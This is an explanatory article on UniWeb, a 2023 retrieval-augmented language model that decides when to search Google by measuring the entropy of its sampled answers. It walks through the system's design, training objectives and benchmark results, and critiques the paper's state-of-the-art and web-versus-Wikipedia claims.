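# UniWeb: Junyi Li's language model that searches the web when it is unsure

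## The problem UniWeb was built to solve

UniWeb is a language model (a program that answers questions and writes by predicting one word after another) that searches the web when its confidence in an answer is low. Li, Tang and colleagues described the system and tested it on 16 tasks in *The Web Can Be Your Oyster for Improving Large Language Models* (2023). It is part of research on retrieval, which means fetching text from an outside source and giving it to a model along with the question.

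The paper's first example asks which popular Korean show was recently approved for a new season. Li and colleagues put this question to T5, a language model that Google researchers published in 2019. On its own, T5 answered "The Walking Dead", which is an American series. It answered correctly when given a CNN story from June 2022 reporting that Netflix had ordered a second season of the South Korean drama "Squid Game".

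The first answer was wrong because a model like this knows only what it learned from its training text. Its developers collect a large body of text, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts that text well. What it learns about the world is spread across these parameters, which don't change after training, so it can't learn anything published later unless someone trains it again. Netflix released Squid Game in 2021, after T5's original training text was collected, so T5 could not have learned the answer from that text.

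Training text is incomplete as well as out of date, and a model retains only some of what it contains. Larger models retain more, but as Li and colleagues point out, they cost much more to train and run, and they still learn from text collected up to a fixed date.

Li and colleagues link both gaps to hallucination, which is output that sounds plausible but is false or unsupported. A program that predicts the next word always produces one, even if its training text didn't cover the subject. In the example, "The Walking Dead" is a plausible answer because it is the name of a popular show that its network renewed many times. The claim that outdated or incomplete knowledge can lead to hallucination comes from a 2022 survey by Ziwei Ji and colleagues. The UniWeb experiments do not test it directly, since they score answers against references and do not count hallucinations.

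Researchers call questions of this sort knowledge-intensive tasks. *The Web Is Your Oyster* (Piktus, Petroni and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition, a task that nobody could reasonably expect a person to do without looking something up. It then widens the definition to include tasks that need common sense. Li and colleagues do the same, so UniWeb's 16 tasks range from naming the creator of *Star Trek* to filling in how many symbols in a row win a game of tic-tac-toe. Most people could do the second without looking it up, which suggests that a system might not need to search every time.

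### Retriever and generator

Systems that look things up generally have two parts. A retriever takes the input, such as a question, and returns a small number of passages, short pieces of text from some larger collection. A generator, which is the language model proper, reads the question together with the passages and writes the answer. If X is the input, P a set of passages and Y the output, the probability of a given output is

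Pr(Y | X) = Σ Pr(P | X) × Pr(Y | P, X)

where the sum runs over the sets of passages that the retriever might return. The first factor belongs to the retriever and the second to the generator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a retriever has an 80 percent chance of returning the CNN story, that the generator answers "Squid Game" 90 percent of the time with the story and 5 percent of the time without it. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 73 percent. A weak retriever caps what a good generator can do, and a perfect retriever is of little use to a generator that ignores its passages.

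Two systems from 2020 set the pattern: REALM, by Kelvin Guu and colleagues, and RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), by Patrick Lewis and colleagues. Both retrieved passages from Wikipedia and did well at question answering. Their retrievers were trainable neural networks, so when a passage led to a right answer, training made the retriever more likely to return similar passages. Training thus adjusted both factors in the formula at once.

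Other groups had built models that searched the web, but each was designed for a single task. WebGPT, which Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2021, answered questions from web pages. Its developers hired people to judge how accurate the answers were and used those judgments to improve the model. Mojtaba Komeili and colleagues (2021) built a similar system for conversation. Li and colleagues object that it searched for every dialogue without considering whether the dialogue called for it. They wanted one model to handle many kinds of task and to search only for some inputs. They believed UniWeb was the first web-searching model to cover such a range.

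### An archive of the web or a search engine

The title of the UniWeb paper echoes that of a 2021 paper by Piktus and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, and UniWeb borrows much else from it. The earlier group asked what would happen to systems built around Wikipedia if a large part of the web replaced it. Wikipedia had been the natural choice for researchers because it is accurate, well organised and small enough for experiments with demanding models. But it does not cover everything, and relying on a single source introduces that source's biases. They give the example of Joëlle Sambi Nzeba, a writer and activist born in Belgium, who had no Wikipedia page when they wrote, although a search of their web collection found a short biography of her.

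Piktus and colleagues called the collection Sphere and took it from CCNet, a cleaned archive of web pages. CCNet is built from Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, by removing duplicates, identifying each page's language and sorting pages into three tiers of quality. They kept the top tier in English from August 2019, the version closest in date to their copy of Wikipedia, and dropped every page whose address contained "wikipedia.org". That left 134 million documents, which they cut into 906 million passages of 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Their copy of Wikipedia had 22.2 million passages of the same length, so the web collection was about 41 times as large.

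Sphere is less independent of Wikipedia than those figures suggest. CCNet scores pages by how well a language model trained on Wikipedia predicts their text, which favours pages written somewhat like an encyclopedia. Piktus and colleagues also estimated that more than 5 percent of Sphere's passages were probably copied from Wikipedia, and that 47 percent of Wikipedia's passages had an equivalent in Sphere. Even so, systems using Sphere matched or beat those using Wikipedia on several tasks.

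The group also released its indices, the data structures that let a program find relevant passages without reading all 906 million. One was for BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. The other was for a neural retriever, which compares texts through lists of numbers meant to capture their meaning. The neural index took up 1.9 terabytes, and the group released software for spreading such an index over several machines. The group wanted to make researchers less dependent on commercial search engines, which much of the earlier work on the web, including WebGPT, had used.

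The main argument for an archive is that it allows good experiments. Researchers who use a search engine can't see why it ranked certain pages first. An archive stays the same, so two groups can run different retrievers over identical text and know that any difference in the answers comes from the retrievers. Piktus and colleagues also wanted to see search engines tuned for human readers compared with retrieval designed for neural networks, which an open index makes possible.

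Li and colleagues still chose Google. They considered earlier systems' retrievers inferior to a mature search engine, and they wanted wider coverage and, above all, fresh pages. Of the two papers' opening examples, a bigger collection is enough to find Joëlle Sambi Nzeba, but the other requires news from June 2022, which no archive from August 2019 contains.

The Squid Game example is better evidence for using live sources over frozen ones than for using the web over Wikipedia. Li and colleagues report that Wikipedia returned no results for the question, but they do not say which copy they searched. The copy in their main experiments dates from 1 August 2019, two years before the show came out. If they used that copy for the example, the search failed because the copy was too old, and a current one might well have contained the answer.

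Using Google has drawbacks, which Li and colleagues acknowledge in the UniWeb paper. They could influence the search only through their queries, so they had little control over the results. Web pages vary in quality, and some contain errors or harmful material; the researchers relied on Google's safeguards to keep out the worst of it. Search results also change as Google revises its methods and people publish new pages, so anyone who repeats the experiments will get different results. Li and colleagues promised to release the addresses of the pages they used, which helps somewhat, though pages change and disappear.

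Google's rankings can't be trained along with the language model, so the first factor in the formula is fixed and all the learning has to happen in the generator. For UniWeb's large-scale training, Li and colleagues retrieved passages from the same August 2019 archive, using the BM25 index that the Facebook group had built. They used Google for the later stage of fine-tuning and testing. This split seems sensible, because an archive can supply passages for a very large number of training examples cheaply and repeatably, while questions about last week need a live search engine. However, it also means that the web text used in large-scale training was tidier than what the model later received from Google.

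### The paper and its authors

Four of the paper's six authors worked at Renmin University of China in Beijing: Junyi Li, Tianyi Tang, Wayne Xin Zhao and Ji-Rong Wen. Jingyuan Wang was at Beihang University and Jian-Yun Nie at the University of Montreal. Li was also affiliated with Montreal. Nie and Zhao jointly supervised Li's doctorate, according to Underline's *Junyi Li*. Li received doctoral degrees from Renmin in 2024 and Montreal in 2025, according to the computer science bibliography dblp's *Junyi Li 0001*. Li then worked at the National University of Singapore, where Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, studied false statements by reasoning models. By October 2025, Li was affiliated with the Department of Data Science at City University of Hong Kong, according to the title page of Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), *PAL-UI*.

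Li and colleagues posted the UniWeb paper on the preprint server arXiv on 18 May 2023 and revised it six days later. A conference version, *The Web Can Be Your Oyster for Improving Language Models*, appeared that July in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, a companion publication to the association's annual conference. The preprint's title has "large language models" instead of "language models", and the conference abstract uses "pretrained language models" throughout. In a note with the preprint, Li and colleagues wrote only that they had slightly revised the title and content.

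The conference wording describes the system better. UniWeb has 406 million parameters, the same as the large version of BART, a text-generating model from 2019. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion, more than 400 times as many. This difference matters when applying the findings to newer systems. A small model stores less information, so it probably gains more from searching, and its estimates of when it needs to search may differ from those of a much larger model.

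### Two questions

Access to the web solves the problem of the missing news story but leaves two others. One is deciding when a model needs to search. Often it already has the answer, and searching then adds delay and the risk that a poor page will lead it to abandon a correct answer. Li and colleagues warn that low-quality pages may lead a model to make plausible but false statements, the problem retrieval is supposed to fix. A system that always searches takes this risk with every input. To search selectively, it needs a way to tell which of its answers are shaky before it has seen any evidence. UniWeb does this by measuring how much its own sampled answers vary.

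The model also has to learn to use what it finds. Its parameters reflect an older and smaller collection of text than the pages a search returns, so the two sometimes disagree. Li and colleagues call this a discrepancy between encoded and retrieved knowledge, and they added a training task to reduce it. For example, a model trained before 2021 has no training text that mentions Squid Game as a show. To answer the question about Korean television, it has to take the name from the page, even though its parameters favour a series that appeared many times in its training text.

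## How UniWeb decides to search and uses what it finds

UniWeb first generates 200 answers to the input from its parameters alone. If they mostly agree, it answers without the web. If they vary a lot, it sends the input to Google, filters the resulting pages and adds the remaining text to its input before answering. Li and colleagues call the first step self-evaluation, and they use the same calculation later to choose among pages.

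### Measuring confidence

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Sampling means picking tokens at random in proportion to those probabilities, and repeating it can produce different answers to the same question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues suggested in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that these answers should be similar when the model has learned the answer and varied when it is making one up.

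UniWeb measures this variation as entropy, the average of minus the log probability of whole outputs:

H(Y | X) = E[−log Pr(Y | X)] = E[−Σ log Pr(wᵢ | X, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)]

X is again the input and Y an output the model might produce. E is the average over all possible outputs, weighted by how likely the model is to produce each one. The tokens of Y are w₁, w₂ and so on, and each term in the sum uses the probability of one token given the input and the tokens before it. Nobody can list every possible output, so UniWeb averages over its 200 samples. It searches if the result is above 4.0.

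Suppose the model has a 90 percent chance of answering "The Walking Dead" and a 10 percent chance of answering "Squid Game". With natural logarithms (Li and colleagues do not name a base), minus the log probability is 0.105 for the first answer and 2.303 for the second. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.33, which is below the threshold of 4.0, so UniWeb does not search. An average of 4.0 corresponds to about 55 equally likely answers, or 16 if the logarithms are in base 2. Fifty-five is a lot of uncertainty for a factual question.

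| What the model might output | Entropy | Search? |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers, at 90 and 10 percent | 0.33 | No |
| Five equally likely answers | 1.6 | No |
| A hundred equally likely answers | 4.6 | Yes |
| A 40-token reply with an entropy of 0.2 per token | 8.0 | Yes |

The last row shows a weakness of the formula. Because it adds up the entropy of every token, a long reply can exceed the threshold even when the model is nearly certain of each word. A token has an entropy of 0.2 when the model gives one candidate a 95 percent probability and another 5 percent, and a reply made up of such tokens exceeds the threshold if it is longer than 20 tokens. UniWeb's tasks include conversation and ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, and it probably searches for nearly all of these inputs whether or not it needs to. The usual remedy is to average over tokens, as Soudani, Kanoulas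 and Hasibi (2025) explain in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*.

Multiple-choice tasks have the opposite problem. In half of its 16 tasks, UniWeb has to choose a label or one of up to five listed options. Even a random choice among five options has an entropy of only 1.6, so with a threshold of 4.0 UniWeb would never search. Li and colleagues give no other threshold and do not report how often UniWeb searched on each task. They do report that replacing the web with Wikipedia lowered its scores on some of these tasks, so it almost certainly did search on those. They may have applied the rule differently on multiple-choice tasks, and anyone rebuilding the system would have to choose a threshold for each type of task.

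Entropy also counts differences in wording. If a model always names the same nuclear reactor but words the name in four equally likely ways, its entropy is 1.4, even though the answer never changes. A later measure, semantic entropy, avoids this by grouping answers that mean the same thing before calculating entropy.

Kadavath and colleagues concluded that entropy was "not a robust measure" of whether a model knows an answer. It helped separate the trivia questions their models got right from those they got wrong, but on a programming test it became less useful as the models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs. This problem matters less for UniWeb, whose tasks mostly have short answers. However, UniWeb has about half as many parameters as the smallest model in the Anthropic study, which had 800 million, so it needed its own evidence that entropy works.

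On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, the average entropy was lower for questions UniWeb answered correctly than for those it got wrong. Li and colleagues chose the entropy threshold of 4.0 from a plot of these results. The results support using entropy for short factual questions, but they don't show that the same threshold suits the other 15 tasks.

### Two cheaper tests

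In an appendix, Li and colleagues describe two other ways to decide when to search, both adapted from Kadavath and colleagues. One is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. UniWeb generates five answers, then receives a prompt with the question, the highest-scoring answer and the other four as "brainstormed ideas". If it labels the highest-scoring answer false, it searches. In their example, the model is asked who was the third president of the United States. The proposed answer is James Monroe, and the other ideas include the correct answer, Thomas Jefferson.

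This needs far fewer samples, but it depends on a skill small models may lack. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better at judging their own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probability the models gave to "true" typically stayed near 50 percent. Seeing several samples helped them judge short answers but helped less with long ones, which is the drawback Li and colleagues mention. Li and colleagues also produced their samples differently, using beam search, which looks for the most probable outputs and normally returns five different ones. The samples therefore don't show whether the model would have given the same answer four times out of five, which would help in judging its confidence.

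The other test uses a single answer. It averages the negative log probability of the answer's tokens, and UniWeb searches if this average, called the loss, is above a threshold such as 0.5. The 40-token reply that scored 8.0 under the entropy formula has a loss of about 0.2, so UniWeb would not search. Kadavath and colleagues averaged over tokens because harder programming problems need longer answers, so a sum would have mixed up length with uncertainty.

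Averaging can hide the model's doubt about an important word, though. Suppose 39 tokens of a reply each contribute 0.05, and the fortieth, a person's name, contributes 4.0 because the model gave it less than a 2 percent chance. The average is 0.15, well below the threshold, so UniWeb would not check the name.

Li and colleagues plot both measures against correctness on HotpotQA. They do not report how the whole system performs when either replaces entropy, so it is unclear whether 200 samples lead to better decisions than one. Generating 200 answers certainly takes more computing than generating one. It may even take more than a search would, although the answers are mostly short and the model is small, but Li and colleagues give no timings.

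### Confident mistakes

None of these tests can detect the model's confident errors, because they all rely on its own probabilities. The model in the worked example had a 90 percent chance of naming the wrong show and would not have searched. This is a serious gap in a system meant to supply recent facts. An old fact may appear thousands of times in the training text, so the model gives the same outdated answer in nearly every sample.

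Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, measured a related kind of error. They took questions that a model reliably answered correctly, asked them in a different setting, such as a child wanting help with a school project, and collected the answers that were now wrong. In 10 to 40 percent of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. The pattern also appeared when they measured certainty by semantic entropy, and in a model with 27 billion parameters. They excluded cases where the model had learned something false, so their percentages do not measure how many outdated answers UniWeb would miss. That share could well be higher, since an outdated model has no correct answer stored that could make it less certain of the old one.

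Outdated answers are common even in much larger models. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested 12 models on medical recommendations that official bodies had reversed. All were perfect or nearly perfect on reversals from long before their training, but on recent ones accuracy fell to 87 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 61 percent for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. This part of the study did not measure confidence, so it does not show how many of the errors an entropy test would have flagged.

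### Sending the question to Google

When the entropy is above the threshold, UniWeb sends the input to Google word for word and takes the top ten pages. Li and colleagues chose ten after comparing results from different ranks. Accuracy fell with lower-ranked pages, but pages ranked sixth to tenth were about as useful as the top five.

Using the input as the query needs no training or second model, and it suits ordinary questions, which Google handles well. One test question asked which teams would play for third place at the 2022 World Cup. Google's top result was a Yahoo Sports page naming Croatia and Morocco, while the top passages from the older Wikipedia and CCNet collections were about the 2014 and 2018 tournaments.

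Many of UniWeb's inputs are not ordinary questions. When the task is to complete a missing fact, the input is a name and a relation joined by a separator marker, such as *Star Trek* and "creator". In conversation, the input is the dialogue so far, most of which may be irrelevant to the fact the next reply needs. A question that combines two facts can also fail as a single query if no page contains both. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it might help to break complex questions into simpler queries, as other researchers have trained models to do.

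Eight of the 16 tasks, including fact checking and open-domain question answering, use datasets built on Wikipedia. For these tasks, the researchers also required the top passage to come from English Wikipedia. This is a sensible way to score well on those datasets, but it means UniWeb did not rely on Google's ordinary ranking for half of its tasks.

### Filtering the pages

Because a web page also contains menus, advertisements and text on other subjects, UniWeb keeps only the five paragraphs most similar to the input as that page's passage. To find them, it extracts the page's text, splits it into paragraphs and turns the input and each paragraph into lists of numbers, as a neural retriever does. It then compares the lists by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two lists point in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues do not name the model that produces the numbers.

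This removes irrelevant text with little computation, but it selects text by topic without checking whether it is true. It can also favour a paragraph that repeats the question over one that answers it. If an article names a show in its first paragraph and later reports that "the series" will return, the later paragraph may score low even though it contains the news.

UniWeb then repeats its confidence test for each passage. It adds the passage to the input, calculates the entropy of its answers and keeps the passage if the entropy is low. A useful passage should narrow down the model's answers, as the CNN story did for the question about Korean television. If UniWeb draws 200 samples per test, ten passages require another 2,000 samples.

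Soudani and colleagues used entropy to measure the uncertainty of Llama 2, a model from Meta, on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Average entropy was 1.29 when the model had no document, 1.11 with an irrelevant one and 0.34 with a relevant one. A large drop in entropy is therefore a fair sign that a document is relevant, although irrelevant text also lowers it.

They also looked at questions that the model answered correctly alone but wrongly after BM25 retrieved a document. Average entropy fell from 0.93 to 0.64 in these cases, although a good measure of uncertainty would have risen. The drop was not statistically significant, but the drop in semantic entropy for the same questions was. When a document corrected a wrong answer, entropy fell further, to 0.35. Ranking passages by entropy might therefore favour helpful ones, but a fixed cut-off could easily let misleading ones through too.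 Li and colleagues do not give a cut-off for this stage. If they reused 4.0, a passage would pass even if it left the model with 50 equally likely answers.

A false page that states its claim clearly would pass easily. For a question about how many symbols in a row win at tic-tac-toe, the top CCNet passage was from a wikiHow page that described playing on a larger board, where a player needs four in a row. The page is on topic, so its paragraphs would be similar to the question, and its definite number could make the model more confident of the wrong answer.

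A page that was true when it was written can mislead in the same way. Ahmed and colleagues took questions that models had answered correctly without help and gave the models one genuine but outdated document on each. With no instruction to trust the document, Llama models changed 30 percent of these answers to wrong ones and Qwen models changed 37 percent. When the prompt told them to follow the document, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading an outdated document. The models also followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100 percent of trials, so they were using the documents without checking whether they still applied.

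This is a good argument for UniWeb's first test. If the model is confident in a correct answer, it never searches, so an outdated page can't change that answer. Outdated pages can still change correct answers that the model is less confident in, and neither stage of the filter checks a page's date.

### Training the model to use passages

UniWeb starts from MVP, an earlier model by four of the same researchers. In *MVP*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BART further on 50 labelled datasets covering seven kinds of text generation. These included question answering and conversation, so UniWeb's starting model was already trained on some of the tasks UniWeb would have to do.

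Li and colleagues then trained UniWeb on all 16 tasks in a single text format. Each input begins with the retrieved passages, followed by a short instruction such as "Verify the following claim", the original input and any answer options. The output is always text, even when it is only a label. This shared format lets one model learn every task without separate parts for each, and what it learns from one task may help with another.

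The largest dataset has about 3 million training examples and one of the smallest has fewer than 10,000, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1. To keep the large datasets from dominating, Li and colleagues sampled from each in proportion to the square root of its size, which reduces the ratio to about 18 to 1.

They trained the model with two objectives. The supervised one, which they call knowledge-intensive learning, uses the known answers:

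L(KIL) = −Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, X, P)

The w's are the tokens of the correct answer, and X and P are again the input and the retrieved passages. The loss is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. If the answer were a single token, a probability of 50 percent would give a loss of 0.69, and 90 percent would give a loss of 0.11. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss over millions of examples. Some passages will be irrelevant or wrong, like the one about tic-tac-toe. Because the target is still the correct answer, the model may learn to disregard some bad evidence as well as to use good evidence.

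The other objective is continual knowledge learning, in which the model fills in names missing from retrieved passages:

L(CKL) = −Σₖ Σⱼ log Pr(sⱼ | p̃ₖ)

The retrieved passages are p₁ to p_K, p̃ₖ is passage k with its names masked, and each sⱼ is one of the masked names. A separate program finds and masks the names of people, places and organisations. For example, given "The reactor at Three Mile Island in the ____ partly melted down in 1979", the model should fill in "United States". Masking names is reasonable because many of the tasks require a name as the answer.

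The exercise comes from Guu and colleagues' *REALM* (2020), which used the same kind of name-finding program and also masked dates. On a set of real Google queries, REALM gave exactly the right answer 38.2 percent of the time after this training, compared with 35.3 percent after masking random stretches of text and 32.3 percent after masking random tokens.

That result may not carry over to UniWeb. In *REALM*, the model filled each blank using another retrieved document, and Guu and colleagues excluded the document the sentence came from so that the model couldn't copy the answer. UniWeb masks the retrieved passage itself and fills the blanks using only the rest of that passage. This trains it to store facts from web text in its parameters, which is a different skill from finding an answer in a document. Guu and colleagues noted that earlier work had not found that masking names made much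 difference in ordinary training without retrieval, which is closer to what UniWeb does. Li and colleagues do report lower scores without the exercise, so it seems to have helped. *MaskSearch* (2025), a later system for training search agents, returned to filling blanks using retrieval and also masked technical terms and numbers.

Continual knowledge learning does not keep the model up to date, because the passages for large-scale training came from the August 2019 archive. BM25 selected ten passages for each of about 6.5 million examples. It was a sound choice of retriever, since Piktus and colleagues found that their neural retrievers could not beat it overall on this archive, although neural retrievers usually did better on Wikipedia.

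UniWeb's input can hold 1,024 tokens, so ten passages of 100 tokens leave little room for the question. Passages made from five web paragraphs may be even longer, in which case the filter has to discard most of them or the system has to cut them short. Fusion-in-Decoder, the strongest system that Li and colleagues compared with UniWeb, avoids this by encoding each passage separately with the question and combining them only when it writes the answer.

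The other difficulty is that the confidence test measures how the model answers without passages, but every example in large-scale training came with them. Fine-tuning may have given the model some practice at this, if it left out the passages for examples that passed the test. Otherwise, the entropy used to decide whether to search would come from a kind of input the model had rarely seen since its training as MVP.

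## What the experiments show

Li and colleagues report that UniWeb had the best score on 11 of its 16 tasks, which is a good result for a model with 406 million parameters. This is weaker evidence that searching the web helps than it first appears, because UniWeb also differed from its competitors in training, size and search method, and on half of the tasks the researchers directed Google to Wikipedia.

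### Tasks and competitors

Eight of the tasks test factual knowledge. In FEVER, a fact-checking task, the model labels a claim true or false. In T-REx and zsRE, which are slot-filling tasks, it supplies a missing fact. In Natural Questions (real Google queries), TriviaQA (questions by trivia enthusiasts), HotpotQA and ELI5, it answers open-domain questions, which can be about almost anything. In Wizard of Wikipedia, it writes the next reply in a conversation.

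The other eight test common sense. Four are question-answering tasks: CommonsenseQA covers general knowledge, SocialIQA social situations, CosmosQA everyday stories and PIQA physical objects. In NumerSense, the model fills in a number missing from a sentence, and in WinoGrande it decides which of two things an ambiguous sentence refers to. The last two are inference tasks. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, and in αNLI it picks the best explanation of how a story got from its beginning to its end.

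For 11 of the tasks, the score is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA use exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer, ignoring case and punctuation. Wizard of Wikipedia and ELI5 use F1 and ROUGE-L, which give partial credit for shared words. For example, if the reference answer is "Three Mile Island Unit 2 reactor" and the model answers "Three Mile Island", the exact match score is 0. The F1 score is 0.67, the harmonic mean of 1 (all of the answer's words are in the reference) and 0.5 (they make up half of the reference). ROUGE-L is similar but counts only words that appear in the same order.

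Two of the competing models, BART and T5, answered without retrieval. The others were REALM, RAG, and versions of BART and Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) that retrieved passages from Wikipedia or CCNet. Many of their scores come from the 2021 paper by Piktus and colleagues. The table gives 11 of the 16 results, with scores out of 100.

| Task | Measure | T5, no retrieval | Best competing retrieval system | UniWeb |
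|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Accuracy | 80.31 | 89.12 | 91.69 |
| T-REx | Accuracy | 50.63 | 82.19 | 83.58 |
| zsRE | Accuracy | 10.34 | 71.53 | 72.42 |
| Natural Questions | Exact match | 28.50 | 49.86 | 54.37 |
| TriviaQA | Exact match | 35.90 | 78.21 | 77.01 |
| ELI5 | ROUGE-L | 20.60 | 17.41 | 18.34 |
| CommonsenseQA | Accuracy | 72.56 | 73.63 | 75.34 |
| NumerSense | Accuracy | 59.71 | 66.70 | 69.23 |
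| PIQA | Accuracy | 78.67 | 81.66 | 79.77 |
| SocialIQA | Accuracy | 74.16 | 74.36 | 73.17 |
| αNLI | Accuracy | 77.48 | 77.94 | 77.23 |

Retrieval helped greatly on some factual tasks. T5 without retrieval completed about a tenth of the zsRE facts, while UniWeb completed nearly three quarters. On nearly every common-sense task, the differences were a few points at most. UniWeb trailed at least one other model on TriviaQA, PIQA, ELI5, SocialIQA and αNLI, and on the last three it scored below T5 alone.

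Some of UniWeb's leads are too small to matter. On HellaSwag it scored 82.12 against 81.96 for FiD, a difference of about 16 questions out of 10,042. Li and colleagues give no margins of error. The commonsense scores also come from development sets, which researchers use to make choices during training. These scores may be slightly too high because Li and colleagues kept the version of the model that did best on validation data.

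### Was it near the state of the art?

The UniWeb paper's introduction claims "(near) state-of-the-art performance on all 16 tasks", meaning scores close to the best published. But Li and colleagues took many of the competing scores from a 2021 paper and left out higher ones that it also contains. A system by Michael Glass and colleagues scored 84.36 on T-REx, and one by Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues scored 23.4 on ELI5. On zsRE, FiD scored 73.96 with a neural retriever that Piktus and colleagues had trained partly on web pages and then used to search Wikipedia. With these scores included, UniWeb leads on 9 tasks instead of 11.

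The same version of FiD scored 51.59 on Natural Questions, which reduces UniWeb's lead from 4.5 points to 2.8. Li and colleagues included this retriever's results on CCNet but not those on Wikipedia, which were better on seven of the eight factual tasks.

Stronger systems had also appeared by 2023. Gautier Izacard and colleagues described one in *Atlas* (2022), which Li and colleagues cite but leave out of their tables. Atlas beat UniWeb on all seven factual tasks on which both were tested. Its lead was less than 2 points on FEVER, T-REx and Wizard of Wikipedia, so "near" is fair for those, but on HotpotQA it scored 50.6 and UniWeb 40.73. Atlas has 11 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as UniWeb, so UniWeb did well for its size.

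The claim is hard to defend on common-sense tasks. Piktus and colleagues wrote that they were not competing with the state of the art on these tasks, because much larger models without retrieval already held it. One was UNICORN, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 described in *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021). It scored 91.8 on CosmosQA, where UniWeb scored 80.96, and led by 10 to 12 points on four other tasks. The comparison is approximate because UNICORN's scores come from public leaderboards rather than development sets, but that difference can't explain a gap of 10 points.

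A smaller model in the same paper is a more useful comparison. Lourie and colleagues trained T5-large (770 million parameters) separately on six of UniWeb's commonsense tasks. Without retrieval, it beat UniWeb on five of them, each time by less than a point, and lost only on WinoGrande, by 77.0 to 78.74. UniWeb's tables also include a T5 of this size, but its scores are lower than Lourie and colleagues' on five of the six tasks. On HellaSwag, for example, UniWeb beats the T5 in its own tables by 2.3 points but trails Lourie and colleagues' by 0.7. Some of UniWeb's apparent gains from searching may therefore come from comparing it with a T5 that could have done better.

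### What else differed between the systems

Li and colleagues attribute UniWeb's success partly to training on all 16 tasks together and partly to its use of the web. The competing retrieval systems were trained on one task at a time, so the main tables don't show how much each factor contributed.

Training a model on several tasks can change its scores by as much as most of UniWeb's leads on commonsense tasks, even if the model never searches the web. When Lourie and colleagues trained T5 on five commonsense tasks and then on a sixth, it scored 0.2 to 2.0 points higher on the sixth than after training on that task alone. When they only trained it on all six at once, its WinoGrande score fell from 77.0 to 72.1.

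UniWeb and FiD also differ in size. For the factual tasks, Piktus and colleagues built FiD on the base version of T5, which has 220 million parameters. UniWeb is nearly twice that size. For the common-sense tasks they used the large version of T5, which is nearly twice the size of UniWeb. This may partly explain why UniWeb's leads over FiD are generally bigger on the factual tasks. FiD had the advantage of normally reading 100 passages for each question, while UniWeb had at most ten.

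The experiments do not test FiD with the passages that Google returned. That test would show whether the better results come mostly from the search engine or from UniWeb's training or filtering of pages.

### Did the web beat Wikipedia?

Li and colleagues conclude that broader sources produce better results, with Wikipedia performing worst and the live web best. But for the eight factual tasks, they required Google's top passage to come from Wikipedia, which undermines this conclusion.

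The wording, "require the search engine to retrieve the top-1 passage" from the English Wikipedia site, is ambiguous. It could mean that UniWeb received only the best-matching Wikipedia passage, and so did not use the wider web at all for these tasks. It could also mean that a Wikipedia passage came first and passages from other sites followed. In that case UniWeb had both sources, while its competitors had either Wikipedia or an archive that left out Wikipedia's own pages. Either way, the comparison is closer to a test of Google against earlier retrievers at finding passages in Wikipedia than to a test of the web against Wikipedia.

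The high scores on zsRE seem to come mostly from Wikipedia. FiD scored 71.53 when it searched Wikipedia and at most 43.92 with CCNet. UniWeb scored 72.42 with Google, but only 43.25 when Li and colleagues replaced Google with CCNet. Piktus and colleagues explain that a web archive does badly on slot filling because these datasets include many obscure people and things, while the web has much more text about popular ones.

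Using Google may have put UniWeb at a disadvantage on older questions, because it searches the current Wikipedia, while the competing systems used a copy from August 2019. *Atlas* tests the effect of newer copies on Natural Questions, whose queries date from around 2018. Its system scored 64.0 with Wikipedia from December 2018, 62.4 with the August 2019 copy and 59.6 with one from December 2021. Some answers had changed in the meantime, such as the last time Ireland beat England at Twickenham. UniWeb may have lost a few points in the same way, which makes its 54.37 on this task somewhat more impressive.

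Piktus and colleagues provide better evidence that the web helps. On TriviaQA, FiD scored 78.21 with BM25 and CCNet, well above its best Wikipedia score of 72.73 and slightly above UniWeb. They suspected that the archive might contain trivia websites with the test questions, so they removed passages that repeated a question word for word. The results hardly changed. On NumerSense, they used the same reader and BM25 with both sources, and accuracy rose from 62.30 with Wikipedia to 66.70 with CCNet. On SocialIQA, it fell slightly. The web seems to help with some kinds of question, but UniWeb's factual scores add little support for this.

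Li and colleagues do not report checking whether the pages Google returned contained test questions. Any effect on UniWeb's scores is probably small. The *Atlas* researchers estimated that 2.8 percent of the questions in a set of exams appeared in their copy of CCNet, and removing the suspect passages lowered the score by about half a point. But UniWeb searched the live web years after most of its test questions became public, so it could have found a larger share of them.

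### Removing one part at a time

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to test how much that part contributes. It avoids many of the problems above because the rest of the system stays the same. Li and colleagues report ablations on five tasks and say they found similar patterns on others.

| Version | zsRE | Wizard of Wikipedia | CommonsenseQA | PIQA | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
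| Full UniWeb | 72.42 | 20.87 | 75.34 | 79.77 | 77.23 |
| Wikipedia instead of the web | 70.23 | 16.34 | 62.77 | 77.45 | 74.46 |
| CCNet instead of the web | 43.25 | 17.23 | 70.89 | 79.45 | 76.01 |
| No self-evaluation | 68.34 | 19.17 | 67.44 | 76.80 | 73.90 |
| No continual knowledge learning | 69.70 | 19.09 | 66.70 | 76.57 | 75.01 |

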